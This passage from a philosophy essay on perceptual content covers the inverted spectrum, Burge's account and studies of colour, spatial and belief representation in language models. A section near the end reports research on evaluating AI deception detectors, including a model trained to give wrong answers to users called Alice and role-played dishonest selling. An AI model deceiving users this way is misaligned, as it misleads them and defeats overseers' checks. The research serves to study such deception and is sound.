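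Martin Davies took up McGinn's case in the early 1990s, in a debate about whether two people with identical brains could perceive different shapes. The answer depends partly on whether causes or behaviour should determine what an experience represents. If behaviour should, then moving a man to a place where round things cause the experiences that square things used to cause would not change what those experiences represent, as long as he kept making the same movements. They would still represent square things, so he would be wrong more often.

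An externalist can try to avoid the conflict by changing the example again, so that strange forces in the new place bend the man's straight movements into curves and his finger follows the plate's rim. Round things then cause his experience and his behaviour suits them, though his brain is the same as before. This makes it much more tempting to say that he sees the plate as round. Anyone who agrees must accept that his behaviour counts as evidence only when described in relation to the things around him, because his brain sends his muscles the same instructions in both places.

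When cause and behaviour conflict, neither seems to be the better evidence in every case. A man who misses the plate's rim but describes the plate as round and prefers it to square ones probably sees it correctly and has poor control of his hand. If everything he did suited a square, we would have much stronger reason to think he sees a square. He would also keep failing, which gives us reason to expect few creatures like him. The example is hard to apply to colour, because hardly any action suits violet things as such, whereas following a straight line suits only a straight edge.

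### How perceptual psychology attributes content

The theories so far try to explain content in terms of something else, such as causes or selection. The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks this is a mistake, and that we should instead look at how scientists who study perception attribute contents. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he discusses what he calls *anti-individualism*, the view that most representational states are the kinds of states they are partly because of how an individual, or its ancestors, interacted with the environment.

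Burge holds that perceptual psychology explains how we come to see things accurately and when we fall into illusions. These explanations already use the idea of accuracy, and he thinks they are successful enough that they don't need to be restated in biological terms. He also objects to explaining the content of perceptual states by their biological function. These states may help an animal survive, but he thinks their role is "to get something right".

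His account of what makes a state perceptual centres on *constancies*. A perceiver keeps representing the same property of the same thing while the stimulation that reaches the eye varies. Lightness is a simple example. The amount of light a surface sends to the eye is the amount that falls on it multiplied by the share it reflects. Suppose two surfaces each lie on a grey table that reflects 20 per cent of the light.

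| Surface | Light falling on it | Share reflected | Light reaching the eye from the surface | Light reaching the eye from the table | Surface ÷ table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper indoors | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Black cloth in the sun | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 2,000 | 0.2 |

The black cloth sends five times as much light to the eye as the white paper, yet the paper looks white and the cloth black. A visual system could achieve this by comparing each surface with its background, since the ratio in the last column does not depend on how bright the light is. If a subject's response stays the same when an experimenter dims the lamp but changes when he replaces the paper, we can reasonably say that her visual state represents the surface and not the amount of light. A plain covariation theory does not easily settle which of the two the state represents, because both the surface and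 the light in her eye help to cause it.

Psychologists who attribute contents in this way need to know which differences a perceiver can detect and how her responses hold up when lighting, distance or angle changes. Burge adds, more generally, that a creature probably perceives the kinds of properties that mattered to how its ancestors ate, mated and found their way around before any of them could represent anything. This counts against saying that an animal perceives patterns on its own retina, or Quine's undetached rabbit parts, but it doesn't show whether a perceiver represents one particular content or another, such as violet or yellow.

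Such tests would not distinguish Invert from Nonvert. Both women can tell a violet card from a yellow one, and both still treat the violet card as violet when the lighting changes. A psychologist would explain these abilities by attributing to both women states that represent violet. To say that Invert represents the card as yellow, the psychologist would have to suppose that her visual system corrects precisely for the lighting but gets the colour wrong every time. This would not improve the psychologist's predictions, and it would undermine the explanation of how she sees things accurately.

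Burge distinguishes two versions of the case. If two individuals and their ancestors have interacted with their surroundings in the same way, and red things normally put both into corresponding states, he thinks one cannot see as green what the other sees as red. But he thinks what it is like to see red depends mainly on the brain, so it may differ between them if their physical make-up differs in the right way. Both would still see a fire engine as red. On his view, inspecting the nerves behind Invert's eyes could give us evidence about what her experience is like, but it would not show that she sees any colour wrongly.

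An intentionalist will reply that psychologists have never had to decide whether Invert perceives colours correctly or misperceives them. Their experiments show that Invert's visual states track the colours of surfaces as the light changes. The conclusion that these states represent those colours correctly also requires the assumption that patterns of interaction with the environment determine what a state represents. The intentionalist rejects that assumption when she says that Invert misperceives.

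## Evidence of representation in language models

A *language model* is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple numerical units, trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. When asked about plums, it will generate text stating that ripe ones look violet, that violet is closer to blue than to yellow, and that plums go well with cinnamon.

A language model's talk about colour is weaker evidence of what it represents than Invert's talk is of what Invert represents. People wrote the sentences the model learned from, usually because they saw or believed something. The model might produce "Ripe plums look violet" because it represents plums as violet or because people often write such things, and the sentence is about equally probable either way. We also can't infer what the model represents from physical similarity to us, because it has no eyes or brain.

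But researchers have one advantage with language models that they don't have with people. They can record every number in a network while it processes a text, change any of them, and run the network again on the same text.

### Directions and colours in rotated worlds

One way to test whether a model only repeats what it has read is to ask it about a world that nobody has written about. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, did this with GPT-3, a text-only model from OpenAI, and four smaller models. They represented a world as a grid of 0s with a single 1. A grid with the 1 in the top right corner, for instance, was labelled "northeast". They gave the models labelled grids for some directions, such as north and east, and then asked them to label grids for others, such as south and west.

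In the colour version, each colour was an RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light. The models received 63 codes with their colour names, mostly from one region of colour space, such as the reds. They then had to name colours from another region, such as the blues.

Web pages often list colour names beside their codes, so a model might have memorised the answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the worlds. In a rotated world, "north" might label what we call east, and "east" what we call south. This structure-preserving mapping changes what every word applies to but keeps the relations among the words. In a third kind of world, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed those relations. The table gives the share of GPT-3's first answers that were correct.

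| Words to be worked out | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

The smaller models did no better on directions than guessing among the direction words. The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", but equally so in all three worlds.

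*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a look-up table could hardly explain GPT-3's success with rotated colours. Nobody had written down the rotated names, so stored answers, like those in Block's imagined machine, would have been wrong.

The same result also shows that the training text had done little to fix which direction GPT-3 would call "north". It learned to use the word for east about as easily as for north. It had picked up how the direction words are related, but those relations fit the world in several orientations, so GPT-3 needed the examples to identify the right one. The colour results suggest that it had learned less about colour than its accuracy might imply. Rotating the RGB codes preserves the distances between them but generally not the asymmetries of human colour vision, such as yellow being lighter than blue. A model that relied on those asymmetries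 should have done worse in the rotated worlds. Patel and Pavlick suggest that a rough sense of which numbers are close together may have been enough.

Later, more demanding tests of direction include *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which asked models to work out the coordinates of objects from compass directions after swapping or rotating the axes. Across this and other tasks, models kept some ability under the unfamiliar rules but did clearly worse than under the usual ones. *Theory of Space* (2026) requires a model to explore simulated surroundings, then give each object's coordinates, list the objects in the order they would appear as it turned on the spot, and work out its own position from what is in view. As with the belief that a shop is a bakery, fewer interpretations fit the behaviour when many different tasks depend on the same content.

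### Colour similarities in models and people

Patel and Pavlick took their colour names from *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021). That study compared text-trained models' internal representations of colour words with a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. It found a significant correspondence, which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

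Kawakita and colleagues compared models' judgements with people's in 2024. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the difference between the colours in every pair drawn from the 93 colours their human participants had rated. The prompt identified each colour only by a code. They then matched the models' colours with the participants' without using labels, by the same method they had used to compare groups of people. As a check, they repeated the matching with two standard formulas for colour difference.

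| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB colour formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB colour formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% |

GPT-4 could not have got its result just by applying either formula to the codes, because both formulas failed the matching test. GPT-4 matched the typical participants better than smaller groups of them had matched each other, but this does not mean that GPT-4 resembles people more than they resemble one another. The comparison with GPT-4 used ratings averaged over all the typical participants, which gives a less noisy structure.

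The prompt began by telling GPT-4 that people had described the pairs of colours, so it may have been predicting what people would say. Someone blind from birth who had read a lot about colour could try to do the same. Kawakita and colleagues say it is unclear whether GPT-4 has internal representations of colour like ours.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement of colour descriptions in the middle layers of several more recent models resembles perceptual colour space. This resemblance breaks down in the later layers, which prepare the next word. The resemblance is stronger for descriptions that contain a basic colour word than for figurative ones. Whether a model seems to share our colour structure may therefore depend on which layer one examines.

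Some networks, such as CLIP, learn to match pictures with their captions. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human judgements of colour similarity in *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), and CLIP came closest to the detailed human structure. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) reports that, for pictures of 1,854 objects, CLIP's similarities aligned well with people's, but a network trained without captions matched none of the objects correctly. We would expect this if part of the human structure reaches the networks through our words, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

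Training on captions does not guarantee a close match to human colour associations. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 CLIP-like networks on 100 words that people associate with colours. In every family of models, error was well above the human level in a substantial share of the results, which depended heavily on the training data.

### Accurate predictions from a poor model of the domain

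In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The routes it gave almost always followed real streets. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that these routes implied, it contained streets that do not exist, including some that would have to pass over others. When they forced the network to make detours, it often failed to find its way from the new position, though a driver with an accurate map could have done so easily.

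A later study concerned planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the changing positions of the sun and planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further on a different task, which was to give the gravitational force on a planet at each point in its orbit. By Newton's law, this force is

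*F* = *G* *m*₁ *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant.

The network was given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system and predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on the forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a computer program to find the formula that best fitted its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison system that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

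The comparison system had an advantage. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network had little chance to learn the masses from the positions. That might explain errors in the strength of the force, but not a failure to make the force weaken with distance.

Still, the network may represent where the planets are without representing the forces on them. Kepler predicted planetary positions in the seventeenth century without knowing Newton's law, and we would not conclude that he failed to represent the positions.

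A simpler case shows how a network can have information without relying on it. A counter moves along a row of five squares, and a network that sees only the list of moves learns to predict the next one. From square 1, the lists "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to square 2. Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled each square 0 or 1, trained the network on a few lists labelled by their final square, and looked at how it labelled other lists. They repeated this with many random labellings. A network that relied on the counter's position would always give the same label to lists that end on the same square, and often give different labels to lists that end on different squares.

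They tested five types of network, including the *transformer*, the type behind most present-day language models. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different squares. Yet the moves it predicted were always legal. The networks were more likely to mistakenly treat two squares alike if they allowed the same next moves, as squares 2, 3 and 4 do, because the counter can move either way from each of them.

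But a network that never predicts an illegal move must keep some record of the difference between squares 2 and 4, because the counter can move left twice from square 4 but only once from square 2. The labelling test therefore shows that the network made little use of this information in learning a new task, not that the information is missing.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. At each point in a text, the activity of a layer is a list of numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

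score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

A score above zero counts as a yes. Researchers adjust the probe's weights until its answers are right for one set of examples, then test it on another.

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player encloses a line of the other's discs, those discs change colour. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves such as "D3, C5", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. It learned to predict legal moves, and probes could read from its activity what was on each square.

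How complex a probe needs to be can depend on what it looks for. Li and colleagues needed a more complex kind of probe to find black and white discs. Neel Nanda and others later found that the simplest kind was enough if it looked for the current player's discs and the opponent's.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activity, but not that the network uses it. Tree rings, for example, carry information about past rainfall that the tree does not use. A complex probe might even work out the board position itself, since the list of moves is enough to determine it. To test whether the network used the information, Li and colleagues altered its activity so that the probe read one of the discs as the other colour, and then let the network continue. It now tended to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board.

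The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has used such experiments to explain when we may call an internal state of a language model a representation. She gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents some property:

- the pattern carries information about the property;
- later processing uses this information to perform the task;
- the pattern can misrepresent, so that it sometimes occurs when the property is absent and leads the system into the corresponding mistake.

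Probes test the first condition, and interventions test the other two. After Li and colleagues intervened, the network predicted moves as if a white disc were black, which is the kind of mistake the third condition requires.

To call this a mistake, we need a standard of correctness. A supporter of teleosemantics can find one in the network's training, which kept the changes that improved its predictions. Unlike Swampman, the network has a history of selection. But training rewarded correct predictions of moves, so the network may have needed to track only the features of the board that affect which moves are legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained one type of network to report the whole board, it often reported a board that had some discs wrong but allowed the same moves as the real one. As with the frog that snaps at small dark things, a history of selection may be compatible with several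 accounts of what is represented.

### Internal states that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) applied such methods to the Claude models, large conversational models made by their company, Anthropic. They wanted to find the internal states that a model can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, then or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts, since a state may be connected with a word in one context but not in general. This gave them a direction for each word in the space of possible activity. They call the technique the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

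Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the model's internal activity pointed strongly in the direction for "soccer". The researchers swapped the amounts of activity along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions and left the rest unchanged. For example, if the two directions were at right angles, activity that went 3 units along "soccer" and 0.5 along "rugby" would now go 0.5 units along "soccer" and 3 along "rugby". The model then answered "Rugby".

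We should partly expect this, because Gurnee and colleagues had defined the directions by their effects on words. They therefore also asked the model to talk about each concept and measured its typical activity. They divided this activity into a part made up of word directions, which accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They then swapped concepts in three ways, with changes of equal size for the two parts, and counted how often the new concept was among the model's five most probable answers.

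| What they exchanged | New concept among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept's activity made up of word directions | 59% |
| The rest of the concept's activity | 5% |

The remainder's effect disappeared when researchers also prevented it from reactivating the word directions. A small part of the activity therefore seems responsible for what the model can report about a concept.

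The lens can also reveal states that the model does not express at the time. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. As the model wrote "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although the copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation.

A model can use information that is not available for it to report. When the model had to continue a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when the same passage followed a question about when the events took place. A model's statements may therefore leave out much of what guides its behaviour.

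### What interventions leave open

Let *f* be the rule that takes a system from an input to an inner state, and *g* the rule that takes it from that state to an output. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can learn only the combined rule, *g*(*f*(*x*)), but researchers who can record and alter the inner states can learn *f* and *g* separately. For example, they can find out whether a network relies on a record of the board or on a shortcut, and whether the same state guides both its statements and its actions. Researchers can therefore use interventions to find out which inner differences exist and what effects they have.

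However, we may be able to assign contents to the states in more than one way. Suppose we exchange black and white throughout a game of Othello, including the discs on the board at the start. The list of moves stays the same, and every move is still legal if White begins. The network was trained only on lists of moves, so its training fits both versions. We can read a state as "black disc on D3", or as "white disc on D3" if we reverse the colours in all the other states too. An intervention cannot favour either reading, because both predict the same moves after every change.

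We cannot swap the player to move with the opponent in the same way. A legal move encloses the opponent's discs between the player's own, so the two kinds of disc have different roles, and an intervention that swaps them in a single line can make a legal move illegal. It seems more natural to say that the network represents whose disc is on each square and does not represent colours, although a philosopher who thinks that causes determine content might say that it represents colours if its lists came from games on real boards.

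Some networks have inner states that could change places without any effect on behaviour. Suppose two units in a layer both send signals to a unit in the next layer, which adds them up. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be how active the two units are, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the strengths of their connections. The total is

*v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂.

If we swap the units along with all their connections, the sum stays the same for every input. The unit in a given position might then respond to the word "red" in the original network and to "green" in the altered one, but the two networks would always produce the same outputs. Hardly anyone would say that one of them misrepresents red, because a unit's position in a layer doesn't determine what it represents. A philosopher who says that Invert misperceives, however, needs something that ties a state to a content independently of its connections, such as the experience's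 phenomenal character or its evolutionary history.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning arises from *conceptual role*, or how internal states relate to one another, and that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. On this view, exchanging the two units does not change meaning. If colour concepts relate to one another as irregularly as human colour experiences seem to, each will also have a role that no other colour concept shares.

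Relations among inner states may not be enough to connect any of them with the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) takes Patel and Pavlick's colour results to suggest that language models may learn a structure nearly the same as that of RGB space. But GPT-3 could also attach its colour words to the rotated codes, so the relations among the words did not determine which codes were right. To say which colours the words stand for, we also have to consider what they apply to, for example in the speech of the people who wrote the training text. A causal theorist might accept this indirect connection, as we accept that people can talk about Aristotle through a long chain of speakers. Others will say that a model must itself interact with coloured things.

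### Whether language models have beliefs

A model might represent that it is raining without believing it, just as a novelist can describe a storm she knows never happened. To attribute beliefs to a system, we have to know how it uses its representations.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some AI systems have beliefs and desires. They discuss *language agents*, which combine a language model with a memory and a planning routine. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident's observations and goals are sentences in a file, which the language model uses to plan the resident's day. One resident's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in the town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and took their suggestions into account.

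The resident wanted to hold a party, according to theories that identify beliefs and desires with dispositions to act and to form other mental states. Theories based on interpretation or the intentional stance also imply this, because it would be hard to make sense of so many conversations without attributing this desire to the resident. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that almost all the theories they consider allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. Block would resist the argument by rejecting those theories, but his stored-list machine is a poor comparison because the resident revises its plans in response to what happens.

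Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to models like ChatGPT themselves. They start from ordinary descriptions of what a model does, such as answering a question, and argue that whoever answers a question knows something and whoever knows something has beliefs. A sceptic will question the first step, since a talking clock also answers a question when it tells someone the time. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a model can also explain its answer and respond to an objection.

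They also observe that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist but not with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that a better performance could just make the illusion stronger. They compare the impression to seeing faces in clouds and call it *linguistic pareidolia*, though they add that not every attribution of psychological states to AI systems has to be mistaken. The lasting impression is evidence that models have beliefs only if it would be less likely to last if they had none.

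In 2025 Chalmers proposed a research programme called *propositional interpretability*, which aims to explain a system's inner states as attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a bridge is safe or wanting to reach the other side. Ideally, we would have a complete record of these attitudes as they change. The task resembles Lewis's radical interpretation of Karl. Present methods provide much less. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. The Jacobian lens may show "bridge" and "safe", but we cannot tell from these words whether the model believes that the bridge is safe, hopes so or is wondering about it.

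Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards in 2024 for deciding whether a model's inner states are something like beliefs.

- *Accuracy:* the states should be mostly right about matters the model is in a position to know.
- *Coherence:* they should fit together logically. For example, the model should not be more confident that it is cold and raining than that it is raining.
- *Uniformity:* the same kind of state should mark what the model takes to be true in different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
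- *Use:* the states should guide what the model does.

An internal state that only tracked what most people would say might pass the accuracy test on many topics. To distinguish it from a belief, researchers could look at questions that most people get wrong but the model has good information about. They could then alter the state and see whether the model's answers and plans change accordingly.

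In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that we can yet tell what models believe in many of the cases that matter. To test a method for detecting deception, researchers need clear examples of a model trying to cause a false belief. But they often get false statements by putting the model in a fictional situation. If a model told to play a dishonest salesman praises a broken car, it may be trying to deceive the customer or only playing the part.

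Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts itself across conversations may be lying, or it may be sincere each time. Some falsehoods may not involve beliefs about the listener. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be like a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. An observer can test the dog by looking sceptical. If it keeps whining as before, it is probably following a habit, not trying to change the observer's mind. Researchers can similarly vary a model's prompt to check whether its statements depend on what the listener seems to believe.

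Role-play does not rule out beliefs. An actor playing Hamlet says many false things, but he will leave the stage if the theatre catches fire, so some of his beliefs do not change with the part. If the opening words of a conversation could change everything a model treats as true, it would be hard to say which beliefs belonged to the model and which to the character. Researchers can test for this by giving a model many roles and checking whether the same inner states persist. Gurnee and colleagues report that when a Claude model plays another character, the lens shows it marking its own responses as fictional. This suggests that internal evidence can sometimes distinguish playing a part from sincere speech. Smith and colleagues think beliefs are especially difficult to attribute in simple conversations. An agent that pursues a goal over several days, like the one planning the party, gives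 an interpreter more evidence.

### Content, feeling and moral status

A complete record of a model's beliefs would not tell us whether it feels anything. Intentionalism does not let us infer feelings from beliefs, because it is a claim about experiences, and other states have content too. Someone in a dreamless sleep, for example, still believes that Paris is in France. Gurnee and colleagues compare the states they studied with *access consciousness*, in which information is available for reasoning and report, but take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. A model's own statements are weak evidence about this, because its training text is full of people's descriptions of how things feel.

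Some arguments about moral status appeal to belief and desire instead. The desire-satisfaction theory of wellbeing holds that a subject's life goes better when its desires are fulfilled. If the theory is true and language agents have desires, some things are good or bad for them. It would then be better for the resident of Smallville if the party took place, whether or not the resident could enjoy it.

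Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an agent does not have to be conscious to have wellbeing. They point out that we could plausibly know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether the aliens were conscious. An opponent can accept this and still hold that nothing is good or bad for a being that has no experiences. Someone who thinks that desiring a thing means being disposed to take pleasure in it will also deny that an agent without feelings has desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not claim to have settled the matter, but they think our uncertainty is enough reason to reconsider how we treat AI systems that may have wellbeing.

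Their argument also depends on what an agent desires. The resident's goal is written in English in its file, but the file affects the resident's behaviour only through how the language model processes it. If we could reassign the contents of the resident's beliefs and desires together, as we did with Invert's tomatoes, its behaviour would fit more than one account of what would be good for it.
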